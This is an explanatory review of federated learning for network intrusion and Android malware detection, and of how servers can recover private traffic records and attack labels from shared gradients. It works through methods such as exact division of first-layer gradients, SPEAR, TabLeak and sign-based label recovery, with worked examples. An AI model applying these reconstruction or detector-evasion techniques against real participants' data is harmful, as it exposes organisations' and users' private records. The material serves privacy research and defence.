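# Federated learning for intrusion and malware detection: what shared model updates reveal and how they can be protected

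## How detectors are trained together and what the participants share

In federated learning, several participants train one machine-learning model while each keeps its data to itself. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the resulting changes to a server. The server combines the changes into one improved model and sends it back, and the cycle repeats. In computer security, the participants may be companies, internet providers, home routers or phones. The model is a detector that classifies network traffic as harmless or hostile, or apps as legitimate or malicious.

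A detector improves with the variety of its training data, but few owners will hand over the records it needs: logs of who connected to whom, lists of the apps on a phone, and traces of successful attacks. In federated learning, participants keep their records and share model updates computed from them. These updates can still reveal information about the records. How much they reveal depends on what the records look like and how the training runs.

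### From traffic and apps to rows of numbers

These detectors work on tables. For network traffic, each row usually represents a flow, meaning the packets that two machines exchange over one connection. The columns, or features, hold the flow's duration, its protocol, the bytes sent each way and the timing of the packets. Software computes the features from the raw traffic before training, and the model then assigns each row a label.

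Feature sets vary considerably in size. *Federated Learning for Malware Detection in IoT Devices* (Rey, Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues, 2021) describes each packet with 115 numbers. These are statistics on the size, count and irregular timing of recent packets, calculated over five time windows from 100 milliseconds to one minute. One is the mean size of packets sent between the same two addresses in the last ten seconds. The data come from N-BaIoT, a public collection of traffic from nine household internet of things (IoT) devices, including doorbells, cameras and a thermostat. It contains traffic from each device when clean and when infected with Mirai, BASHLITE or both. These are types of botnet malware, which hijacks devices and links them into a network that attacks other machines on command.

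For Android apps, the features often come from the manifest, a file that declares an app's permissions, its screens and background services, and the hardware it needs. Gálvez, Moonsamy and Diaz (2020), in *Less is More*, extracted some 370,000 distinct features from the manifests of 50,000 apps and kept the 100, 200 or 500 that best separated malicious apps from clean ones. Each app then becomes a row of ones and zeros, where a 1 means that the app has a given feature, such as a request to use the camera. Other detectors run the app and log its system calls, the requests it makes to the operating system. These logs reveal more about the app's behavior than its manifest does, and if they come from a real phone, they also reveal more about the owner's activity.

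Most training also needs a label for each row, either benign or attack, or the name of the particular attack. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until the output matches the labels as closely as possible. If nobody has labelled any attacks, a team can train a detector on benign traffic alone and use it to flag whatever differs. Rey and colleagues also built a detector of this kind. It compresses each row of 115 numbers to 29, then rebuilds the row from those. The rebuilt row closely matches the original only when the traffic resembles the benign training data, so the detector raises an alarm when the rebuilding error exceeds its average on benign data by more than one standard deviation.

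### Why one network's records fall short

Rey and colleagues also tested how detectors perform when participants train alone. They gave eight participants one device each, kept a ninth device out of training, and rotated which device was left out. Anomaly detectors trained alone passed only 59.66% of the new device's benign traffic, raising false alarms on about four in ten harmless packets. Federated detectors passed about 92%, within one percentage point of a detector trained on all participants' pooled data. On devices already seen in training, the detectors trained alone passed slightly more benign traffic than the federated ones (97.38% against roughly 95%) but caught only 88% of the attacks, while the federated ones caught nearly all. When the training data included labelled attacks, the accuracy gap between the two on the new device shrank to about one percentage point. One device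 per participant is an extreme case, and a company with a thousand assorted devices would have less to gain from federated training.

Even the operator of a very large network can see too little of an attack to detect it. *United We Stand* (Wagner, Kopp and colleagues, 2021) examined traffic at eleven internet exchange points, where network operators hand traffic to one another, over about five months of 2020. It looked for amplification attacks, a form of distributed denial of service (DDoS) in which the attacker tricks public servers into flooding the victim with replies. Of more than 120,000 attacks, over 80% escaped local detection, although most of them were visible at three or more of the exchanges. The attack traffic crossing any one exchange often stayed below its alarm threshold, or used only some of the protocols that would have revealed the attack.

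Detectors also become outdated as attackers change their methods to evade them. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (Bi, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that detectors therefore need fresh data, which is becoming harder to collect. European and Californian privacy law restricts what a security vendor may gather from its users, and the makers of phone operating systems have tightened their own rules to match. Organisations hesitate to share data with each other out of self-interest as much as for legal reasons, since a record of a security incident can damage the reputation or business of whoever shares it. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) starts from the same reluctance in DDoS detection, where organisations hold traffic traces that would improve a common model but consider them too confidential to share or centralise.

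### One round of federated averaging

The standard recipe is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced. One round runs as follows.

1. The server sends the current global model, a complete set of parameters, to the participants it has selected for the round. Settings for the training go with it.
2. Each participant takes a batch, a small group of its own records, and runs the model on it. From the errors it computes the gradient: for every parameter, a number that gives how the model's error, averaged over the batch, would change if that parameter rose slightly.
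3. The participant moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error. A setting called the learning rate fixes the size of the step. It then repeats this with further batches, often over several epochs, or complete passes through its data. The result is its local model.
4. The participant sends its update to the server. This may be the local model's parameters or their difference from the global model, and a participant that takes only one step can send the gradient itself.
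5. The server averages what it receives, with more weight for participants that trained on more records. The average is the new global model.

Nguyen, Marchal and colleagues (2018), in *DÏoT*, write the last step as

$$G = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{s_i}{s}\, W_i, \qquad s = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

where $W_i$ stands for the parameters of participant $i$'s local model, $s_i$ for the number of records behind it, $s$ for the total number of records and $G$ for the new global model.

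In a simple example, a model has one parameter, currently 0.50, and two participants each take one step with a learning rate of 0.1. Participant A has 100 records and computes a gradient of 2.0, so its local parameter becomes 0.50 − 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.30. Participant B has 300 records and computes a gradient of −1.0, so its parameter becomes 0.60. The server weights each value by the participant's share of the records and gets (100/400) × 0.30 + (300/400) × 0.60 = 0.525. An unweighted average would be 0.45, which would lower the parameter instead of raising it. For a real detector, the server does the same calculation for thousands or millions of parameters.

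After one local step, it makes little difference whether participants send gradients or updated weights. The server sent out a weight of 0.50 and received 0.30, so it can divide the difference of 0.20 by the learning rate of 0.1, which it also has, to get A's gradient of 2.0. After many local steps, the same division gives only the sum of many gradients, each computed on a different batch and a slightly different model.

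The number of local steps therefore affects privacy, though designers usually choose it for other reasons. Rey and colleagues tried two schedules because they wanted to reduce communication. In one, each participant sent its model after every batch of eight records. In the other, each participant trained for several epochs before sending its model, and repeated this for 30 rounds. The second schedule reduced communication with almost no loss of accuracy. The researchers did not test whether it also made the updates less revealing, because they had excluded privacy attacks from the study.

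### Designs for homes, phones and exchange points

Nguyen and colleagues believed DÏoT to be the first system to apply federated learning to anomaly-based intrusion detection. It protects devices in homes and small offices. These are too weak to run a detector, so the gateway that connects them to the internet monitors their traffic. The gateway reduces each packet to seven coarse characteristics: direction, type of local port, type of remote port, length, TCP flags (markers that open, acknowledge or close a connection), protocol, and the time since the previous packet. Each combination of the seven counts as one symbol, so a device's traffic becomes a string of symbols. A small neural network, trained without labelled attacks, estimates how probable each symbol is after the twenty before it. If more than half of 250 consecutive packets fall below a probability of 1%, the gateway raises an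 alarm. A central service keeps one model per type of device and averages the gateways' updates.

DÏoT flagged 95.6% of the windows of attack traffic from five devices that the researchers had infected with Mirai, and it raised no false alarms in a week of ordinary household use. The researchers simulated the federation in these tests by dividing one training set among the gateways. With 15 gateways, the detection rate was 94.07%, compared with 95.60% for a model trained centrally on the same data.

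Phone owners cannot label malware, so in LiM, a system by Gálvez and colleagues, the server trains several classifiers on its own labelled collection of apps. Each phone downloads the classifiers, applies them to its installed apps and calculates a weight for each classifier's vote. It sends only these few weights to the server, which averages them. In a simulation of 200 phones over 50 rounds, the server's detector reached an F1 score of about 95%, a measure that combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are right. The phones scored lower, at 73.7% in the best configuration, because each phone holds so little malware that even one or two false alarms reduce the score.

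Rey and colleagues place their participants at mobile base stations or other access points, again because the devices are too weak to participate themselves. The participants exchange the parameters of ordinary neural networks. Their design is the closest of those described here to textbook federated averaging.

*FedDef* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) also lists the exchange-point study by Wagner and colleagues among federated designs, but the exchanges in that study do not train a common model. Wagner and colleagues proposed a hub through which exchanges tell each other about attacks in progress. In a low-trust version, each exchange reports its own peak traffic and the addresses of the servers that attackers are abusing. In a high-trust version, it adds the victims' addresses and the volume of attack traffic reaching each one. Wagner and colleagues evaluated the hub mainly by simulation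 on the recorded traffic, and estimated that some exchanges could drop up to 90% more attack traffic locally. Because anyone can read the shared information, they protect the victims' addresses with paid memberships, non-disclosure agreements and repeated hashing (a one-way scrambling of each address), and reveal an address only once the attack on it passes a threshold. Participants in federated learning share model parameters instead, and a list of ten thousand parameters does not prompt the same caution because nobody can tell what it contains by looking at it.

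### What is sensitive in an update

An update could expose, at most, the data used in training. In a typical traffic record, according to Chen and colleagues, addresses and ports identify machines and the services they run, timestamps in sufficient number show patterns of behaviour, and packet sizes and sending rates differ between kinds of traffic. Some detectors use only part of this information. DÏoT's seven characteristics include port types but no addresses, and the 115 features used by Rey and colleagues are statistics about traffic between addresses, without the addresses themselves. Habits remain visible in both. For example, the times at which a smart plug switches on and off give some indication of when people are at home, whatever the plug's address.

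The sensitive information on a phone is its list of apps. Gálvez and colleagues note that an observer can use this list to infer the owner's preferences, profile and behaviour. For example, an app for managing diabetes or for a particular religious community strongly suggests the owner's health condition or religion. A detector that uses only manifest features does not hide the list, because popular apps have distinctive manifests and anyone can download the apps for comparison.

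Labels are sensitive for a different reason. When participants label their records by type of attack, a company's labels show which attacks it has faced, and their proportions indicate how heavily. Bi and colleagues expect organisations to withhold this information to protect their reputation. Coarser labels reveal less. Rey and colleagues merge all ten attacks in their data under one label, so the labels can reveal only the proportion of hostile traffic. DÏoT has no attack labels.

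The training procedure itself leaks some information, even without complex mathematical analysis of the updates. In the system of Rey and colleagues, each participant sends the server its exact minimum and maximum for all 115 features before training, to put the features on a common scale. The researchers acknowledge this drawback. In DÏoT, a gateway asks the central service for the model of each device type in the house, so the service knows which types of device the household has before it receives any updates. The types are numbered rather than named, but whoever runs the service could buy the same products and see which numbers they get. In LiM, a phone's weights stay the same until its owner installs something, so the server can tell when that happens, as Gálvez and colleagues concede.

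Someone who learns what a detector was trained on may also learn how to evade it, a risk that does not arise with most other federated models. Chen and colleagues describe two methods. An attacker with recovered benign records could use them to train a generator, a model that produces new examples resembling its training data, and use it to disguise malicious traffic as that network's normal traffic. An attacker with recovered malicious records and white-box access, meaning knowledge of the model's structure and parameters, could gradually change those records until the detector classifies them as benign. Both methods require that the attacker can recover usable records from an update and that the altered traffic still works as an attack. A malicious participant already has white-box access, because the server sends the global model to every participant. For that participant, a leak would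 add only knowledge of how traffic looks on someone else's network.

### Who could look

| Observer | What it sees | What it can do with its position |
|---|---|---|
| Honest-but-curious server | Every participant's update in every round, the global model and the training settings | Follows the protocol, but stores and analyses what arrives |
| Malicious server | The same | Can also send a chosen participant an altered model, built to make the reply more revealing |
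| Another participant | The global model after each round and its own update; other participants' individual updates only in designs without a server | Can subtract its own contribution and study the remainder |
| Eavesdropper | On an unprotected connection, all that passes between one participant and the server; on an encrypted one, only its timing and size | Can reach what the server sees only by breaking or intercepting the connection |

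The server has access to far more information than any other party, unless the participants use cryptography to hide their individual updates from it. Another participant normally receives only a weighted average, but this can hide little when there are few participants. In the numerical example, A knows that it contributed 0.30 with a weight of one quarter and that the new global parameter is 0.525. If A also knows that B is the only other participant, it can compute (0.525 − 0.25 × 0.30) / 0.75 = 0.60, which is exactly B's local parameter. With fifty participants, the same subtraction would give an average over the other forty-nine.

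Researchers disagree about whether any of these observers deserves attention. Bi and colleagues consider attacks on updates impractical because an outsider would have to take over the server or intercept its connections. They assume a trusted server and secure connections, and evaluate no privacy attacks. Their position is reasonable for outsiders but leaves out the organisation that runs the server. If participants trusted that organisation completely, they would have much less reason to keep their data from it. They would still have some reason to, because the law may forbid even a trusted party from collecting the data, and a server that never held the records cannot lose them in a breach.

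Gálvez and colleagues assume the opposite, that the server can inspect every phone's weights in every round. They tested one attack in which the server computed the weights that each app in the dataset would produce on its own, then looked for an exact match with the change in a phone's weights from one round to the next. It found none. This attack is easy to withstand, however, because it needs an exact match, and a simulated phone could install up to five apps between rounds, whose effects would mix. An attack that ranked apps by how closely they matched the change might do better.

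### Use so far, and a case for doing without

There appears to be no public record of a federated intrusion or malware detector in commercial or government service in 2025 or 2026. This is only weak evidence that none is in use, since a vendor may train a detector this way without announcing it. Google Play Protect, the scanner built into Android, is closed source (Massidda, Soi and Giacinto, *Don't Trust Us*, 2026). The recent literature consists of designs and evaluations. *Federated Cyber Defense* (2025), from the company Sherpa.ai, evaluates federated ransomware detection. *CELEST* (Ongun, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) proposes a federated detector for threats in web traffic, and Ciaramella (2026) proposes one for phones in *A method for real-world privacy-preserving Android malware detection*.

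Massidda and the same two colleagues doubt that federated learning is always the practical choice for private malware detection on Android. It needs elaborate infrastructure to coordinate training across phones, which drop out, differ in their hardware and have to keep sending parameters back and forth. Fitting a model onto a phone for training also takes extra work. The researchers object in principle, too, because users must still trust a federated detector to process their data, and they would prefer to remove the need for that trust.

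Their alternative examines only the app. A program extracts permissions, suspicious calls and network addresses from the app's files without running it, and a simple linear classifier gives the app a score. Apps that score above an upper threshold count as malicious, and those below a lower one count as benign. Those in between run in a sandbox, an isolated test environment with no real user data. The researchers trained the classifier on 38,992 apps from 2024 and the first half of 2025 and tested it on 4,760 from the last quarter of 2025. It deferred 6.7% of the test apps and reached an F1 score of 0.87 on the rest. A single well-chosen threshold, with no deferral, reached 0.84.

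The sandbox was the weak part. Of 50 deferred malicious apps, automatic runs flagged 11 as malicious or suspicious, and having a person tap through the apps raised that to 40. Even with a person using the apps, the sandbox cleared only 11 of 50 deferred benign ones. Massidda and colleagues did not run a federated detector on the same apps, so their results show that the simpler approach works tolerably well, but not which of the two detects more. A federated detector might do well because, as Bi and colleagues point out, logs of how apps behave take a lot of resources to produce on a server but are plentiful on phones.

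How strong the objection is depends on the kind of data. An app is a file, identical on every phone that has it, so a vendor can usually get a copy and study it without involving any user. But a hospital's network traffic exists only on the hospital's network, and no sandbox can produce a substitute for it. For intrusion detection, organizations must therefore still choose between training alone, handing over their records and sharing model updates.

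## How traffic records are recovered from gradients

A participant computes a gradient from its records, and the server knows every part of that calculation except the records, so it can try to work backwards to them. If the gradient comes from a single record, simple algebra is often enough to recover that record exactly. When the algebra fails, the server can start with made-up records and adjust them until their gradient resembles the one it received.

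### Exact recovery by division

The detector that Chen and colleagues attacked begins, like many neural networks for tabular data, with a fully connected layer. Each neuron in this layer multiplies every feature of a record by a weight, adds up the products and then adds one more parameter, the bias. For neuron $j$, this gives

$$z_j = \mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_j$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the record, $\mathbf{w}_j$ the neuron's weights and $b_j$ its bias. The neuron then applies an activation function, most often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

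Let $c_j$ be the rate at which the model's error $L$ changes as $z_j$ rises. A small increase in the bias raises $z_j$ by the same amount, so the bias gradient is simply $c_j$. A small increase in the weight on one feature raises $z_j$ by that increase times the feature's value, so the weight gradients are $c_j$ times the record. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient removes $c_j$ and leaves the record:

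$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_j} = c_j, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{w}_j} = c_j\,\mathbf{x}, \qquad \mathbf{x} = \frac{\partial L / \partial \mathbf{w}_j}{\partial L / \partial b_j}$$

Suppose a flow has only two features, a duration of 0.2 and a byte count of 0.8, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If a neuron's bias gradient is 0.5, its weight gradients are 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The server receives all three gradients and divides 0.1 and 0.4 by 0.5 to recover the two features. It does not need the label or any knowledge of the later layers. It can check the result by repeating the division for any other neuron with a nonzero bias gradient, which gives the same values.

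*Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) credits this method to Phong and colleagues (2017) and to Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues in *Inverting Gradients* (2020). Leaving out the bias would only partly help, because the server could still tell from the weight gradients, 0.1 and 0.4, that the second feature is four times the first. The server needs each feature's minimum and maximum to convert scaled values back into seconds and bytes. In the system of Rey and colleagues, participants send it these values before training starts.

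### Several records in one gradient

Participants usually compute a gradient over a batch, which adds the contributions of several records. Suppose the batch also contains a second flow, (0.6, 0.4), whose bias gradient at the same neuron is −0.25. The sign can differ from the first flow's because the flows may have different labels, so that a higher output from this neuron would reduce the error on one and increase it on the other.

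| | Bias gradient | Weight gradients | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flow | 0.50 | (0.10, 0.40) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| Second flow | −0.25 | (−0.15, −0.10) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| Both together | 0.25 | (−0.05, 0.30) | (−0.2, 1.2) |

The server receives only the last row. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient now gives (−0.2, 1.2), which is twice the first flow minus the second. Averaging over the two flows would halve both gradients and leave this ratio unchanged. In general, the ratio is a weighted mix of the records, with weights that add up to one but may be negative. Here the server can detect the error because no flow has a negative duration. If the second flow's bias gradient had been +0.25, the ratio would have been about (0.33, 0.67), which is also wrong but looks like an ordinary flow.

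ReLU often prevents this mixing. When a record makes $z_j$ negative, the neuron outputs zero and a slight change in its parameters has no effect on the error, so the record contributes nothing to that neuron's gradient. Suppose only the second flow activates another neuron in the layer, with a bias gradient of 0.1. That neuron's weight gradients are (0.06, 0.04), and dividing them by the bias gradient gives the flow's exact values, (0.6, 0.4). This would also work in a batch of a thousand if the other 999 records left the neuron inactive. *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (2021) demonstrated such recovery on images, using the gradients of a randomly initialised network that the server had not tampered with.

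Once the server has recovered one record, it can subtract that record's contribution from the gradient. It runs a copy of the model on the second flow, finds that this flow contributed −0.25 and (−0.15, −0.10) to the first neuron, and subtracts those numbers from the totals. That leaves 0.50 and (0.10, 0.40), from which it recovers the first flow. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) turned this into a complete attack. Each record the server subtracts may leave more neurons with only one unknown record, which the server can recover and subtract in turn.

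Subtracting a wrong candidate would corrupt every later step, so the attack checks each candidate first. The server runs the model on the candidate with every possible label and compares the resulting bias gradients with the observed ones. They match exactly when the candidate is a real record paired with its correct label, but never when it is a mix of records, so the check also recovers the label.

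Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested the attack on seven image datasets and one tabular dataset, HARUS, which describes people's movements measured by smartphones. Their network had 1,000 neurons in its first layer and random starting weights, and the server only observed. On HARUS, the attack recovered every record in batches of 64, but 47.5% in batches of 128 and 11.5% in batches of 256. The attack stops when every remaining neuron mixes at least two unknown records.

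Unusual records are most at risk because they activate neurons that other records don't. In one batch of 256 images, the recovery attack recovered 61, mostly atypical ones, before it stalled. This suggests that in a company's traffic, a rare attack would be more exposed than the routine connections in the same batch. During a flood of near-identical attack packets, the routine connections might be more exposed instead.

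### A theorem about batch size

Chen and colleagues offer a proof that extraction works "when and only when batch size=1". Their formula combines all the neurons in the first layer into a single estimate:

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\sum_j \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_j}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{w}_j}}{\sum_j \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_j}\right)^2}$$

With one record, every active neuron gives the same ratio, so combining them does not change the result. With several records, the formula combines neurons that only one record activated with neurons that several activated, and the result is generally a mix of records. The theorem is therefore right about the limits of this formula, but it does not show that a batch protects its records. A server that examines the neurons one at a time can still find those that only one record activated and recover that record from them. Chen and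 colleagues relied on the theorem when they left extraction out of their tests on batches, although their detector has the kind of first layer that makes extraction possible.

*SPEAR* (2024) contradicts the broader reading of the theorem more directly. Its attack recovers whole batches exactly, without tampering with the model, and does not need a neuron that only one record activated. The first layer's weight gradients form a matrix with one row per neuron, and each row is a weighted sum of the same few records. If the batch has no more records than the model has features or first-layer neurons, an attacker can normally tell from the matrix how many records there are, but not which ones, because many other sets of the same number of vectors could produce the same matrix.

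ReLU again makes it possible to identify the correct solution. In an untrained network, each record leaves about half of the neurons inactive, so about half of the true coefficients in those sums are zero. Wrong solutions have far fewer zeros. For a batch of $b$ records, the attack draws random groups of $b-1$ neurons until it finds groups that one of the records left entirely inactive. Each such group fixes one direction in the solution, and the attack uses the zeros to check whether that direction is correct. The bias gradients then give the scale. The expected number of groups to try grows exponentially with batch size and is about 180,000 for 16 records. The attack recovered batches of up to about 25 images, usually within a few minutes.

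The limit on batch size is tighter for traffic than for images. An image has thousands of pixel values, while a record in KDD99, an old but popular collection of network attacks, has 41 features. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that tabular datasets rarely meet the condition. *SPEAR++* (2025) uses better search methods to reduce computation, but according to Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi it still works only up to about 65 records in a network with 1,000 first-layer neurons and fails at 150.

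### Searching for records that fit

Exact recovery depends on the structure of one layer. A more general approach, called gradient inversion, treats recovery as a search. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) introduced it when many people assumed that gradients were safe to share.

The server starts with a random record and label. It runs them through the current model, which it already has, and computes the gradient they would produce. It then adjusts the record and label slightly to bring this gradient closer to the participant's. Unlike ordinary training, this process changes the data and leaves the model's parameters fixed. After many repetitions, the invented record may closely resemble the real one.

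Zhu and colleagues measured the gap by the squared Euclidean distance. If $g$ is the observed gradient and $g'$ the gradient of the invented data, the search minimises

$$D_{\text{Euclidean}} = \lVert g' - g \rVert^2$$

Geiping and colleagues replaced this with the cosine distance, which compares only the directions of the two gradients:

$$D_{\text{cosine}} = 1 - \frac{g' \cdot g}{\lVert g' \rVert\,\lVert g \rVert}$$

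If an observed gradient is (0.1, 0.4) and an invented one is (0.2, 0.8), the squared Euclidean distance between them is 0.17, but the cosine distance is zero because both point the same way. Ignoring length is useful later in training, because gradients shrink as the model's errors do, but the gradients' direction still depends on the data.

In the original experiments, Zhu and colleagues recovered small images almost pixel for pixel, as well as short passages of text. They used randomly initialised weights and, for the images, replaced ReLU with a smoother activation function because the search needs second derivatives. Batches were harder to recover because the averaged gradient is the same whatever the order of the records. A batch of eight therefore has 40,320 equally good solutions, and the search can waste time moving between them. Adjusting one invented record at a time largely solved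 this, although bigger batches still took more steps.

Geiping and colleagues later recovered high-resolution images from trained networks and argued that averaging over several images or training steps would not protect users. However, *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) considers such a search unlikely to recover images in modern, performance-optimised configurations, even when the gradient comes from a single image. That study's networks are far more complicated than the small fully connected ones most researchers use for traffic features, so the result does not transfer directly to intrusion detection.

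### Reading the label from the last layer

The search goes better if the server knows the label beforehand, and for a single record it can simply read it off. A classifier's last layer produces one score per class, which a function called softmax turns into probabilities. With the usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, the gradient for the score of class $k$ is

$$g_k = \begin{cases} p_k - 1 & \text{if } k \text{ is the true class} \\ p_k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

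where $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives to class $k$. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so only the true class has a negative gradient. Suppose that a detector gives a flow a 70% chance of being benign, 20% of being a flood and 10% of being a port scan, and the participant has labelled it a port scan. The three gradients are 0.7, 0.2 and −0.9, and the negative one identifies the scan.

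If the last layer has biases, the numbers $g_k$ are their gradients and appear directly in the update. Otherwise, the server can use the weight gradients. For each class, these are $g_k$ multiplied by the outputs of the previous layer, and they keep the sign of $g_k$ because ReLU outputs are never negative. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *iDLG*, found that this rule identified the label every time on three image datasets, while the search by Zhu and colleagues identified it in 79% to 90% of cases. The rule holds at any stage of training, but it needs the gradient of an individual record.

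For a batch, the last layer's gradient still reveals something about the mix of labels. The average gradient for class $k$ equals the model's average probability for that class minus the class's share of the batch. An untrained detector with ten classes gives each a probability of roughly 10%, so if the average gradient for one attack is −0.3, that attack makes up about 0.1 + 0.3 = 40% of the batch. This is a serious leak for an organisation that wants to conceal which attacks it has suffered, even if no features are recovered.

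### Tables and the problem of plausible answers

Traffic records combine continuous features, such as duration, with discrete ones, such as the protocol. Searching by small adjustments works for continuous features but is less suited to discrete ones, because there are no intermediate values between, for example, TCP and UDP. It is also hard to tell whether a record has been recovered correctly, because a wrong row in a table usually looks as believable as a correct one, whereas a failed reconstruction of a photograph is visibly noise.

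*TabLeak* (Vero, Balunović and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack designed to address these two difficulties. It represents each discrete feature by several columns, one for each possible value, with a 1 in the column for the actual value and 0 in the others. TCP might be (1, 0, 0) and UDP (0, 1, 0). During the search, the columns can take fractional values, which softmax makes add up to one, so a feature can move gradually from mostly TCP to mostly UDP. At the end, the attack selects the value whose column has the largest entry.

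Searches that start from different random numbers often produce different reconstructions, especially with mixed features. TabLeak therefore runs many searches and combines their results. Since each search may return the records of a batch in a different order, the attack first reorders the rows to match those of the best search, then takes the median of each feature across searches.

Agreement between the searches also indicates which values the server can trust. TabLeak measures it by entropy, which is low when the searches agree and high when their answers are scattered. For a discrete feature with $m$ possible values, if a fraction $q_v$ of the searches returned value $v$, the measure is

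$$H = -\frac{1}{\log m}\sum_{v=1}^{m} q_v \log q_v$$

$H$ is 0 if all the searches return TCP and 1 if they split evenly among all the possible protocols. When $H$ is 1, the server can treat the result as unreliable.

Vero and colleagues tested the attack on four tables of personal data, none of them about network traffic. The figures below give the percentage of features recovered correctly for Adult, a census dataset. The network was untrained and had two layers of 100 neurons, and the server already knew the labels. A continuous feature counts as correct if the recovered value is within a set tolerance of the true value.

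| Records in the batch | TabLeak | Cosine search (Geiping and colleagues) | Euclidean search (Zhu and colleagues) | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95.2 | 91.1 | 61.2 | 53.9 |
| 16 | 89.9 | 75.0 | 60.2 | 55.1 |
| 32 | 79.3 | 66.6 | 60.8 | 58.0 |
| 64 | 73.4 | 62.5 | 61.3 | 59.0 |
| 128 | 71.4 | 59.5 | 62.9 | 61.2 |

The last column gives a baseline for the others: the accuracy of guessing each feature at random, without the gradient, according to how common its values are in the dataset. A real attacker would seldom know these frequencies so precisely. Guessing this way gets more than half of the features right. TabLeak's 79.3% at a batch size of 32 is about 21 points better than guessing, and its advantage at 128 is about 10 points. The older cosine search does slightly worse than guessing at 128. When the server also had to estimate the labels, TabLeak's accuracy fell to 86.7%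 for batches of eight but stayed at 71.4% for batches of 128.

The entropy check makes even a poor recovery useful by indicating which features are likely to be correct. At a batch size of 128, 94.3% of discrete features in the lowest-entropy quarter were correct, compared with 62.8% in the highest-entropy quarter. For continuous features, the figures were 93.5% and 42.2%. Some of this accuracy may come from features that have the same value in nearly every record, since the searches would agree on those and a guess would also be right. Traffic tables often contain many such columns, such as counters that are almost always zero.

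Discrete features were generally easier to recover than continuous ones, with accuracy as much as 30 percentage points higher. Recovery also depended on the size of the network. At a batch size of 32, TabLeak recovered 89.6% of features from a network with three layers of 400 neurons, but only 44.5% from a linear model, which is worse than guessing. A small detector is thus safer against this attack, though it may also be worse at detection.

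Diana and colleagues object that agreement between searches is only a rule of thumb, that it leaves gaps in the recovered records, and that repeating the search ten to thirty times takes a lot of computation. They propose a mathematical test that certifies when the server has isolated a single record, but they assume a malicious server that sends participants specially altered parameters. The check by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi gives similar certainty to a server that only observes. *SPEAR* also avoids most of the guesswork when its conditions hold. On Adult with batches of 16, it recovered all of the discrete features, while TabLeak recovered 97%. Its average error on continuous features was 20.4, compared with 4,922.7 for TabLeak, and it took less than a fifth of the time. The search remains useful where these exact methods do not apply, for instance when the network does not use ReLU.

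### An attack on four intrusion detectors

Chen and colleagues applied both extraction and gradient inversion to federated intrusion detectors trained on four datasets. Two of the datasets distinguish between types of attack, and the other two only separate benign traffic from one kind of attack. Ten participants trained a fully connected network with three layers, the first two using ReLU. The layer sizes depended on the dataset. For KDD99, the network took 41 features as input and had layers of 82 and 123 neurons, followed by one output for each of the 23 classes. Training lasted 300 rounds, and in each round a participant computed one update from a batch of 1,000 records.

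| Dataset | Features | Classes | Detector accuracy | Labels recovered before training | Labels recovered after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD99 | 41 | 23 | 99.6% | 100% | 59% |
| Mirai | 100 | 2 | 92.3% | 100% | 53% |
| CIC-IDS2017 (DDoS only) | 76 | 2 | 98.2% | 100% | 52% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 42 | 10 | 74.6% | 100% | 71% |

The attacker is an honest-but-curious server that knows the network's structure, the loss function and the batch size. It also knows which features are discrete and what range of values each can take. These are modest assumptions, since the server coordinates the training. After the search, the server moves any scaled value below 0 or above 1 back into that range and rounds discrete features to whole numbers.

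To measure the leak, Chen and colleagues defined a privacy score, where lower values mean that the recovered record is closer to the original:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i \in C} |x_i - r_i| + \sum_{i \in D} e_i\right)$$

Here $C$ and $D$ are the sets of continuous and discrete features, $n$ is the total number of features, and $x_i$ and $r_i$ are the true and recovered values of feature $i$. A continuous feature adds the difference between its true and recovered values, both scaled from 0 to 1. A discrete feature adds $e_i$, which is 1 if the recovered value, converted back to its original units, differs from the true value and 0 if it matches. The paper's formal definition instead assigns 1 to a match, but its explanation and results make sense only if a mismatch counts as 1.

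Considerable errors in the features that vary most widely can occur despite a near-perfect score. In an example from KDD99, the undefended detector had a score of 0.00066, whereas one wrong discrete feature out of 41 would have added about 0.024. The server recovered the correct duration, protocol, service and number of bytes received, but its scaled value for the number of bytes sent was 0.000460 instead of 0.000201, more than twice the correct value. This error hardly affects the score because the scale extends to the largest transfer in the data, so everyday transfers all lie close to zero.

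Before training, when the network's weights were still random, the average score was close to zero on all four datasets, and the server recovered every label. After training, the search became less accurate, with average scores between 0.2 and 0.5. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average, so at these scores the search recovered little of a record's continuous features. Extraction remained about as accurate as before, because the ratio of two gradients does not depend on their size. It failed only when the gradients became too small for the computer to divide reliably.

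The decline in label recovery is also weak evidence that training protects labels. On the two datasets with two classes, the rates of 52% and 53% are about what random guessing would achieve if the classes were equally common. But Chen and colleagues searched for the labels and features together instead of using the sign rule from *iDLG*. That rule works on a single record at any stage of training, and their network meets its requirements. A server that used it in the same tests should have recovered nearly all the labels after training too, except where rounding had reduced the gradient to zero.

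The researchers computed each gradient behind these scores from a single record, using 100 records for each setting, whereas the detectors learned from batches of 1,000. Chen and colleagues also ran the search on batches of five and ten, but for these they reported only whether the recovered traffic helped an attacker evade detection, because they could not easily match the recovered records to the originals.

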